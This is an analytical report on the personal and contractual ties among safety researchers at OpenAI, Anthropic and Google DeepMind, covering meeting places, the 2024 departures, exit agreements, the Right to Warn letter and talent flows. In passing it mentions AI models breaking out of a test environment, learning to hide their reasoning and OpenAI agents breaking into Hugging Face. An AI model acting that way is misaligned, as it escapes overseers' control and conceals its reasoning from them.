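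Fletcher and Khan speculate that when a few companies keep hiring from the same small pool, they come to think alike, including about safety. Shared ideas would make a warning quicker to explain, since an Anthropic researcher who mentions reward hacking to someone at OpenAI doesn't need to define it. But they could also lead every company to miss the same danger, so that nobody would know to send a warning.

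They also argue that people who care most about safety tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or for new companies, while commercially minded people stay or come back. If so, each departure creates a tie between OpenAI and a rival but takes away someone at OpenAI who would probably have acted on a call from outside. A researcher who moved to Anthropic in 2021 may find that most of the friends they would have called at OpenAI have since left too.

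### Where people from the three laboratories still meet

Newer researchers can meet people from rival companies without having shared an employer. One of the main places they can do this is Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California. Its undated job advert *Head of Communications* puts the number of people working there at over 100 a week, from dozens of organisations in industry, government, universities and the non-profit sector. *Expression of Interest*, which appears to be a later advert, puts it at over 200. Hundreds more researchers visit for shorter periods each year. These are the centre's own recruiting claims, and they don't break the total down by employer, so the number of regular visitors from the three laboratories could be quite small.

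Jenny Nitishinskaya and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, Sam Bowman and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind were all due to speak at a one-day event hosted by Constellation. Schulman was to take questions, and the programme also included speakers from METR and Redwood Research, which examine AI models and safety methods from outside the laboratories. Every session was optional, and the afternoon included time for private conversations. Constellation also runs a weekly seminar, and in November 2025 it held a day-long workshop for people in the industry.

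Longer stays probably create stronger ties. Constellation funds full-time safety researchers to work from its building for three to six months, and gives some outside teams continuing access. Dozens of participants in its earlier programmes have since taken safety jobs at organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR. Two people who worked there together for a few months before either joined a laboratory could now be working for competitors.

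MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, creates similar ties. According to a staff profile published by Constellation, Henry Sleight built up the MATS programme in London and worked closely with its mentors at Anthropic. Such mentors get to know people early in their careers, some of whom may later join a rival. The London programme is especially relevant because Google DeepMind's staff there are too far away to drop in on a building in Berkeley. One profile cannot show how many former MATS participants now work at each laboratory.

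Researchers from different companies also meet at the Alignment Workshops, a series of gatherings for safety researchers, and at the safety sessions of large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS. These meetings last a day or a few days, so they are better for making acquaintances than for passing on urgent news. Constellation's group chat on Slack, a workplace messaging service, is more useful for that, because a member could alert people at several organisations within seconds. But the message would leave a written record, so a researcher who wanted to avoid their employer's attention would presumably prefer a phone call.

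Researchers at the laboratories post and comment on LessWrong and its smaller sister site, the Alignment Forum, which is devoted to technical work on AI safety. Both sites are public, so a reader at one company can see who at another understands a given problem. But a public post about an unfixed security flaw would tip off attackers, and one about an employer's training methods would reveal them to every competitor. The sites are therefore mainly useful for finding the right person to contact privately.

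Researchers must still honor confidentiality agreements with their employers in all these places, even if a meeting uses the Chatham House Rule. Under that rule, people may repeat what they hear but not say who said it. This makes a warning less convincing when somebody repeats it, since they cannot name its source.

### Acquaintance and distrust

The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic has given people who know each other well several good reasons not to trust each other. In mid-November 2022 OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. The Indian Express, citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that Altman told staff to prepare a competing product as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November, although its officials had considered launching an assistant in March 2023. Anthropic already had a first version of its chatbot,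 Claude, and later said it had held Claude back to do safety research.

The report does not explain how the rumour reached OpenAI, so old friendships may have had nothing to do with it. Still, news of a rival's work got out informally, and OpenAI responded within days by speeding up. A warning could have the same effect. A researcher who tells a friend at a competitor that a new model has broken out of its test environment also reveals that the model exists and roughly how capable it is. If the competitor's managers pay more attention to the model's capabilities than to the danger, they could speed up their own work.

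Relations got worse in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and briefly talked with Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. Altman was back within days, but many employees were furious about the proposed merger and stayed angry. By 2026 the quarrel was public. Altman called Anthropic's advertisements deceptive, and Amodei accused him of exploiting Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. At a summit in India, the prime minister asked everyone on stage to join hands, and the two, who were standing next to each other, refused.

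Plans to sell shares to the public have also made both companies more guarded. Each filed to do so in June 2026, and executives at both pressed their financial advisers for information about the other's plans. Some banks put barriers between the teams serving the two companies to prevent leaks. Presumably, neither company's lawyers would want an employee to tell a friend at the other about a safety failure that would worry investors.

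Nearly all of this evidence concerns chief executives, finance staff and unnamed employees. Safety researchers may get on much better. Leike and Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, well after the quarrel over the merger, and people from the two companies appeared on the same programme at Constellation. In 2025, researchers from all three laboratories signed a joint paper on reading a model's chain of thought.

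Some safety researchers disagree, however, about whether anyone should be associated with OpenAI at all. Christiano's appointment put a former co-author of four people at Anthropic on OpenAI's safety committee, but one person formerly affiliated with OpenAI wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that they had resigned from Constellation over the appointment. They objected that Christiano was committing himself not to speak honestly about the AI companies, and that his views had shaped the centre's strategy more than anyone else's.

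## 2024: departures from OpenAI and the agreements that bound those who left

In 2024 OpenAI lost about half of the people who worked on the long-term safety of AI, and some of them went straight to Anthropic, which created new personal ties between the two companies. The departures also drew journalists' attention to the contracts that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, so the rules for its former employees are unusually well documented.

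### Who left and where they went

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that about 16 remained in late August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The figures imply a loss of about 47%, although Windows Central, citing the same interview, reported that more than half of one team had gone.

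The count leaves out people working on the safety of OpenAI's current products. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record, but the published statement includes no figure of its own. Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, had left four months earlier, so he probably relied partly on former colleagues. He told Goldman he still had friends working on AGI safety there.

Several of those who left belonged to the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) described one member, Leopold Aschenbrenner, as "reportedly fired for leaking information", without giving details. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* also names Pavel Izmailov, another member who left. OpenAI disbanded the team in May, less than a year after creating it.

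| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Next laboratory, if reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | February | None reported |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | None reported |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment researchers | By mid-May | None reported |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-head of superalignment | May | Safe Superintelligence |
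| Jan Leike | Co-head of superalignment | May | Anthropic, May |
| John Schulman | Co-founder | August | Anthropic, August |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | AGI safety | By late August | None reported |

*AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Leike's new job was almost the same as his old one, so he would have understood a technical warning from his former team without much explanation. If Leike and Schulman each knew all 16 people who stayed, their moves created 32 pairs of former colleagues across OpenAI and Anthropic. Each of the other seven safety staff in the last row would create as many as 16 more pairs by joining Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

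Many of these people seem to have left because they had lost confidence in management. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo said there was no coordinated walkout, just people "individually giving up", though he couldn't speak for all of them. Sutskever gave no public reason. Quartz reported that the names of Leike, Aschenbrenner and Saunders were missing from an early copy of the letter in which more than 700 employees backed Sam Altman after the board dismissed him in November 2023. They may have signed a later version.

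OpenAI's remaining researchers had more contacts at rival companies than before, but they may also have become less free to share information with them. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what they could publish. He gave no examples of blocked papers.

### How the exit agreement worked

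On 17 May, a few days after Sutskever and Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing staff choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company. According to her summary, quoted by the blogger Willison, the agreement forbade criticism for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach of it.

Equity was a large part of many employees' pay. OpenAI, a private company, granted units, which work much like shares and vest, or become the employee's own, after a set period of work. At most companies, vested equity is as secure as salary already paid. But the paperwork that new employees signed at OpenAI required a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Few people worried about the requirement, because a general release normally just waives legal claims against the employer.

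Vox published the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave one departing employee, a letter and a release. The letter repeats that anyone with vested units must sign within 60 days to keep them, but under paragraph 24 the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. Anyone who needed longer to find a lawyer had to ask for more time, and Vox saw emails in which OpenAI resisted such requests. In return for signing, the employee received the right to keep units that had already vested.

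Four paragraphs of the release matter most here:

- Paragraph 14 banned disparaging or derogatory statements to "any third party" made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It had no end date.
- Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but was liable if any of them told somebody else.
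- Paragraph 11 let OpenAI take back the equity, claim damages and recover its legal costs if it established a breach.
- Paragraph 12 required the employee to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret "at all times".

The secrecy clause made the non-disparagement clause more effective, because outsiders could not tell who was bound by it. A former employee who did not criticize OpenAI might have had no complaints, or might have signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post of 30 May 2024, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Its list of former staff whose obligations were unclear included Jack Clark at Anthropic and Paul Christiano, then head of safety at a US government institute.

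The figure of 500 is an upper estimate from an incomplete list of former staff, and several people on the list turned out not to have signed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, also disputed the post's reading of another part of paragraph 14, on interfering with OpenAI's business relationships. The post treated it as a ban on anything that would harm the business, but Hilton thought it was only meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business contacts.

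### OpenAI's retreat

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported a few days later that leaked documents cast doubt on his account, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the company was "incredibly sorry" for changing the language only then. It would also remove the clause from its standard exit papers. OpenAI's statement, quoted by Quartz, made an exception for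 people whose terms were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

That exception may have covered some of the people most likely to matter to a rival laboratory. Piper wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that mutual terms applied to Sutskever and probably to Anthropic's leaders. She was otherwise confident that OpenAI had kept its word. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the announcement later told her that OpenAI had released them. She had not heard of anyone without mutual terms who left after 2019 and didn't get the email. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get it, but could get a release by asking.

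Some uncertainty remained even for people who had received an email from OpenAI. One commenter on the post, evidently Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, noted that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, and OpenAI had sent an informal email. Another former employee thought he could criticise OpenAI but still couldn't mention the old agreement, so he said nothing until the company gave him permission.

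Kokotajlo had refused to sign. TIME reports that he believed he was forfeiting equity worth millions of dollars. OpenAI's later promise covered people who had not signed, so he probably kept the equity. His refusal still made his warnings more credible, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. Saunders had signed to keep the right to sell his equity. He told TIME that speaking to the magazine might still cost him millions, although OpenAI had said that it did not intend to enforce the agreement.

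### The confidentiality duty that remained

OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism but kept the ordinary duty of confidentiality. Paragraph 12 barred former employees from disclosing or using confidential information without written consent from the chief operating officer. The term covered trade secrets, data, know-how, policies, operational procedures and staffing. Paragraph 19 kept in force the separate confidentiality agreement that employees had signed when hired.

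The two restrictions apply to different messages. The table shows how the 2024 release would probably have applied to four things a former employee might want to say.

| Message from a former employee | Non-disparagement clause | Confidentiality duty |
|---|---|---|
| A public post calling OpenAI reckless, based on news reports | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The same opinion in a private call to a friend at Anthropic | Possibly forbidden | Allowed |
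| A private call to the same friend about an unpublished training failure | Probably allowed | Forbidden without written consent |
| An account of the failure for a government investigation | Allowed by an exception | Allowed by an exception |

The second row is uncertain because paragraph 14 covered even private statements to any third party, but only if they were made in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. A call meant to prevent an accident at Anthropic has a different purpose. The exceptions in the last row come from paragraph 5, which let people give information to state and federal agencies for investigations. These exceptions are separate from any protections in law.

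OpenAI's May 2024 policy change therefore lifted the restrictions in the first two rows but not in the third, which includes urgent technical warnings. A sender who followed the rules would have to ask one of OpenAI's top executives for written permission, and wait for the answer, before telling a competitor about an OpenAI failure.

Someone who moves to a rival may face this problem even without phoning anyone. Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic and finds that the new team is about to use a reward that, in an unpublished OpenAI experiment, taught a model to hide its reasoning. Warning the team would disclose OpenAI's know-how, and arguing for a different reward on other grounds might count as using it. People who change jobs are probably best placed to give this kind of warning.

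Barnes also thought confidentiality restrained people more than non-disparagement did, because it already covered anything they had seen inside a laboratory. She wrote that many researchers, including herself, had felt unable to share honest criticism "beyond small numbers of trusted people". This suggests that some criticism travels through personal ties, though it does not show that detailed technical information does too.

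She also listed informal pressures. A laboratory might become less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce its secrecy rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for their friends who still worked there. A critic who learns of a danger from a friend at the company may therefore have a reason to keep quiet, because the company may guess who supplied the information.

People may have feared the contracts more than they needed to. Barnes's lawyers advised her that the whole release was unlikely to be enforceable, and she thought OpenAI would only hurt itself by suing someone over reasonable criticism about safety. This is less reassuring for someone giving a private technical warning, because courts are used to enforcing confidentiality agreements. A company that sued over secrets given to a competitor would also look far more reasonable than one that sued over an opinion.

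### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI laboratories published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, seven of them former employees and four current. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only current employee of any laboratory to give his name, and no current Anthropic employee signed.

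The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Whistleblower protections were of little use, they argued, because they mostly concern illegal acts, and many of the dangers were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
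2. Companies should provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should support open criticism and let staff take concerns to the public as well as to those three recipients, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

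Rival laboratories are not among the recipients. The letter was about holding companies to account, which a regulator or the public can do better than a competitor. The third request would not have helped much with a warning about a dangerous training method, because such a method is likely to be a trade secret. Under the fourth, an employee could have published the secret as a last resort, but the letter did not ask for permission to tell only the rival that needed to know. An independent organisation with technical expertise might have passed on a warning quickly, if its agreements with the laboratories allowed that.

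Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on everyone knowing that their colleagues "will keep their confidences". TIME reported that he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". His concern is that managers who expect safety researchers to publish what they learn may exclude them from sensitive projects, leaving fewer people to notice when something goes wrong. Barnes's reason for taking her own agreement seriously gives this view some support. She wanted laboratories to know they could trust her with confidential information, which METR needs for its work.

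The signatories had anticipated part of the objection, accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process where one existed. Saunders went further in an interview with TIME, arguing that nobody can hold a company accountable if information about its mistakes cannot leave it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety committee, but Altman sat on that committee. Saunders saw this as an example of Altman wanting a seat on every body that might oversee him.

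Achiam's argument is strongest where the company responds well to bad news, and the departures earlier that year had given people reason to doubt that OpenAI did. But the argument also applies to private warnings. A researcher who phones a friend at another lab tells far fewer people than one who speaks to a newspaper, but breaks the same confidence and tells someone who works for a competitor.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

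Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements, on a smaller scale. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had never linked them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements, which offer extra money on departure, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June, that anyone who had signed them was now free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

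McCandlish added that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Other participants in the discussion disputed this, and one former employee confirmed that his agreement explicitly forbade him to mention it. Anthropic then said that it did not deny having offered confidential agreements, and that it would keep honouring its obligations where the terms were mutual.

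Nanda published the wording of one such agreement in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. He had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, with no equity to lose, and accepted a cash payment. Both sides promised not to make any "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the agreement's existence secret. The non-disparagement clause allowed disclosures protected by British employment law and reports to the police or regulators. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, and released him from both promises when he asked in 2024.

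Nanda's case also shows that ties to a former employer can survive a secret contract. While working at Google DeepMind, he recommended that several friends take safety jobs at Anthropic. When asked how much he knew about Anthropic's policy work, he said he had heard "various bits of gossip, both as an employee and now", but was not confident that he understood any of it. He was still hearing about Anthropic informally at Google DeepMind, but not in a form he would have acted on.

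Much less is public about Google DeepMind's exit terms. In the discussion of the LessWrong post on OpenAI's agreements, a former employee of both OpenAI and Google's parent company Alphabet, apparently Geoffrey Irving, described his Alphabet restriction as "way more normal". It was a time-limited non-solicitation clause, which typically bars someone from recruiting former colleagues. One contract is not enough to establish the company's general practice. Google DeepMind did not respond when TIME asked about the "Right to Warn" letter.

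### Exit terms in 2026

Little is public about the companies' current terms. The best evidence for OpenAI is still its May 2024 promise to remove non-disparagement clauses and not to take away vested equity. Google DeepMind has made no comparable public statement. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, explained in Axios' *Scoop* that equity there begins to vest after six months, so he left with none. All three companies presumably still require confidentiality, as nearly every technology company does.

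The 2024 reforms protected vested equity, but employees still lose their unvested equity if they resign or are dismissed. For example, a researcher with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would have $1 million vested and $3 million unvested after one year. Before May 2024, criticising OpenAI after leaving could have cost that researcher the $1 million. Today, an unauthorised call to a rival could get them dismissed and cost them the $3 million, which no company has promised to protect.

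The pressure is greatest shortly before a large amount vests. For a newcomer at Anthropic, that includes the weeks before the six-month mark. Someone who has already decided to resign has much less to lose, which may be one reason many public warnings come from people who are leaving. They will soon lose access to the information a rival would need.

In 2024 OpenAI told one former employee that he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed the exit papers. A promise not to cancel his vested units would have been worth little without the right to sell them. Google's shares already trade publicly, so its former staff don't face this obstacle. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned, they will lose most of their control over when former employees can sell.

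Coxon told Axios that he had given up his Anthropic equity and so no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. But he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. People with equity in a former employer profit if it avoids an accident and lose money if the public hears how close it came to one. They therefore have a financial reason to warn a former colleague privately rather than warn the public, though the confidentiality agreement with their current employer forbids them to include its secrets in the warning.

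## 2025 and 2026: how many researchers move between laboratories, and on what terms

People at the frontier laboratories change employers often enough to keep creating personal ties between the companies. But the published figures cover engineers and AI researchers in general and don't count safety researchers separately. The only information on safety researchers is rough estimates and a list of well-known names.

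### Flows of engineers and researchers

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It excluded managers, executives and interns. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that, of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. So 39% joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and presumably most of them still know people at Google DeepMind.

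Zeki also compared hires with departures. Google DeepMind hired about 12 people in these jobs for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The 2025 ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. On their own, these ratios are a poor measure of how likely people are to leave, because a fast-growing company hires far more people than it loses. Combined with growth rates, they give a rough leaving rate. If a company hires R people for each one who leaves, and its staff grows by a fraction g in a year, the leavers make up g / (R − 1) of the staff it started with. Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering staff at 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. The leaving rate is therefore about 21% a year at OpenAI (0.97 / 4.7) and 7% at Anthropic (1.52 / 21). The growth rates seem to be averages over several years, so these leaving rates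 are approximate.

In an older count, SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles, found that 67% of the people OpenAI hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic. OpenAI's rate means that about 18% leave each year, which is close to the estimate from Zeki's figures. SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

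Those two ratios cover 2023 and 2024, and SignalFire (2026) did not update them. They also don't show how many people moved, since eight moves against one and 800 against 100 give the same ratio. SignalFire relied on what people wrote about themselves on LinkedIn. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that OpenAI and Anthropic were still too small and too young to judge their retention easily.

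*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, and counts a job as AI work if its title or description contains any of 213 terms. In 2022 the tenth of companies that attracted the most AI workers took 73.0% of those who moved, up from 55.8% in 2010. But the group of leading companies was less stable in AI than in other work. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the most central companies in the AI network kept that position from one year to the next, against 90.5% in the network of other workers. If frontier laboratories follow the same pattern, researchers will keep gathering in a few places, but the leading laboratory where a friend works today may be less important in three years.

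The study cannot show who moved between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies, so their staff fall outside it. Li and colleagues also treated every subsidiary as part of its parent, so DeepMind counts as part of Alphabet and a transfer from Google Brain to DeepMind doesn't count as a move. They stopped at 2022 partly because the records of job changes got worse after that year. Zeki and SignalFire depend on similar public information about more recent moves, so their figures may have the same problem.

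The number of safety researchers who move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI or Anthropic can be estimated very roughly. DeepMind's two-year retention of 78% means that about 12% of recent hires left each year, and the 2025 forum post on the size of the field put the number of technical safety researchers there at 30. If they leave at that rate, and 39% of those who leave go to OpenAI or Anthropic, as Zeki's engineers did, about 1.4 people a year make the move (30 × 0.12 × 0.39). The real number could easily be several times higher, because the post may have undercounted the team and safety researchers may prefer Anthropic more strongly than other engineers do. Even so, it is probably a handful of people a year, so one resignation can noticeably change who knows whom.

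### Safety staff who moved

The table lists some publicly documented moves since 2024 by people who work on AI safety or are known for it. It includes moves from a government institute, an outside evaluator and a funder, because people from such places often know staff at several laboratories.

| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | May 2024 |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic | August 2024 |
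| John Schulman | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Non-profit policy research | October 2024 |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab | Left November 2024 |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI (reported) | July 2026 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, a funder | Anthropic | November 2025 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | OpenAI | February 2026 |
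| Paul Christiano | US government institute, where he still advises | OpenAI Foundation board | 2026 |
| Tomek Korbak | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI, which dismissed him in autumn 2026 | After mid-2025 |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research, an outside evaluator | OpenAI, which dismissed him in autumn 2026 | After mid-2025 |

Only Leike, Schulman and Scandinaro moved directly between two of the three laboratories, and Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months. Leike seems to be the most useful contact among them for a technical warning, since PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that he went on to co-lead Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Weng led safety work at OpenAI before she left, but Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI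 to build better AI. So she may know many safety researchers without hearing about their current work.

The list is biased towards famous people. Most had led a team, helped to found a company or written something widely read. Nobody on it moved to or from Google DeepMind, although Zeki's figures make it likely that some safety researchers did. Departures also attract more attention than arrivals, because a resignation with a warning makes the news, while a quiet start at a rival may appear only on the researcher's LinkedIn page. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that safety researchers had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week.

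Counts of job moves based on news coverage vary a lot, even for famous people. Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble*, an automated compilation, lists 48 moves between frontier laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026. Keenable's *21 documented moves between frontier AI labs since 2025* lists fewer than half as many for almost the same period. The second gives its figure as a minimum, and the two may cover different companies, but neither is a safe basis for estimating how many safety researchers know each other.

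Carlsmith's move is also one small example of how people handle outside communication when they change jobs. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, although he was writing only for himself. This courtesy does little harm to an essay about a career, but it could use up most of the time available for an urgent warning.

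Some people who could have acted as neutral go-betweens have also joined the laboratories. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists philosophers and economists who left universities for Google DeepMind or Anthropic's research institute in 2026, and a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI. Hashim worries that the companies are absorbing the outsiders best placed to criticise them. The effect on warnings is mixed, because a professor who joins a laboratory hears more about its problems but presumably has to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Brundage left his laboratory, and Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes him as wanting more freedom to publish.

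### What a departure creates and what it ends

When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, their former colleagues gain a contact at Anthropic. But the researcher loses access to OpenAI's internal messages, test results and plans, so what they know about OpenAI becomes outdated.

The first effect can also reverse as more people leave. If n people all know each other and m of them have moved to a rival, m × (n − m) pairs now work at different companies. That number is highest when half the group has moved, and falls to zero when everyone has. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that of ten people who contributed to OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of safety research grants, excluding administrators and communications staff, only three were still at the company in May 2024. If the other seven had all joined Anthropic, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs would have been split between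 the two companies, close to the maximum of 25. Collin Burns, one of the three, had left by late August. If he had joined Anthropic too, the number would have fallen to 8 × 2 = 16. The leavers actually went to different places, so the real number was smaller.

People also tend to leave in groups. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* observes that one major departure can set off others. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, two colleagues who had worked with him on protein structures soon followed. None of the three is known as a safety researcher, but a safety team could break up in the same way.

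A former colleague can still help in several ways without knowing any current secrets, most obviously by saying whom to call. If Anthropic discovered that a thief was using a supplier's account to get into both its own systems and OpenAI's, someone who worked at OpenAI last year might know which security engineer answers the phone at night, and that a message to the general safety address would wait until Monday. They might also know what evidence OpenAI's engineers would want before shutting down the account.

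Vouching for a caller works in the opposite direction. If an OpenAI engineer unknown to Anthropic's security team phones with a warning, a former colleague now at Anthropic can tell the team that the engineer is careful and has never exaggerated a problem. Trust is hard to pass on, but part of that difficulty goes away when the person vouching works for the company that has to decide. Confidentiality is much less of an obstacle to vouching than to sharing technical details. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers did include staffing among the company's secrets, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI suing somebody for recommending a reliable engineer during an emergency.

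But knowledge of whom to call goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether its models could cause catastrophes. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company replaced the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024 without a public announcement. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by spring 2025 and become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI then put governance under a committee whose leadership changes every year, and in February 2026 it made Scandinaro head of preparedness. For anyone who left OpenAI in May 2024, knowledge of who led the team was out of date within about two months. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company announced in July 2026 that another senior safety and policy executive would leave on the 24th.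 That was about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Growth has a similar effect. If OpenAI's research and engineering staff grows by 97% a year, which is Zeki's figure, someone who left two years ago can have worked with at most about 26% (1 / 1.97²) of the people there now. The limit is 16% at Anthropic, with growth of 152%, and 62% at Google DeepMind, with growth of 27%. These limits assume that no one else has left.

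The one-way flow that SignalFire measured also means that Anthropic employs many people who remember how OpenAI works, while OpenAI probably employs far fewer who have worked at Anthropic. Someone at OpenAI with a warning can phone an old friend at Anthropic, who can then find the right person there. Many people at Anthropic once knew the right person to warn at OpenAI, but much of what they know may be two years old.

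People's reasons for leaving may also have changed since the 2024 departures from OpenAI, when distrust of management was common. The Google DeepMind staff whom Nolan interviewed in 2026 talked more about money, low morale, Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. The appeal of such shares has faded at Anthropic, which went public in November, as the commentator Zvi noted at the time in *AI #195*. A resignation over pay is less likely to spoil a friendship than a public accusation, so some of the newer ties may be friendlier than the older ones.

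### Non-compete clauses

In California an employer generally cannot stop an employee from joining a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that restrains someone from practising a lawful profession, and since 2024 state law has applied that rule to contracts signed elsewhere. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore resign from OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. The old employer can still sue over trade secrets, but it can't enforce a waiting period.

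English courts enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly used such clauses to bar some of its AI researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The company kept paying their normal salaries while they had no work to do.

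It is unclear whether Google DeepMind still uses these clauses. Nolan's August 2026 article on departures from the company covers pay, morale and publication rules but does not mention the clauses. In November 2025, the British government published options for limiting or banning non-compete clauses, so the law may also change. The 2025 report concerned only some researchers and did not indicate whether any of them worked on safety.

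During a paid year at home, a researcher has presumably lost access to Google DeepMind's systems and has none at the new employer, so they can neither notice a new danger nor act on a message about one. When they finally start work, their knowledge of Google DeepMind's models is up to a year old. This delay is the clause's commercial purpose, because old secrets are worth less to a competitor, but it also makes the researcher's warnings less useful.

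A researcher barred from taking a job by a non-compete clause can still phone friends. If Google DeepMind grows by 27% during the year and nobody else leaves, about 79% (1 / 1.27) of its research and engineering staff at the end of the year will have been there when the researcher resigned. Some will leave, but it is very unlikely that everyone the researcher knew will go within twelve months. The clause mainly delays when the researcher can join a rival company and vouch for a caller there.

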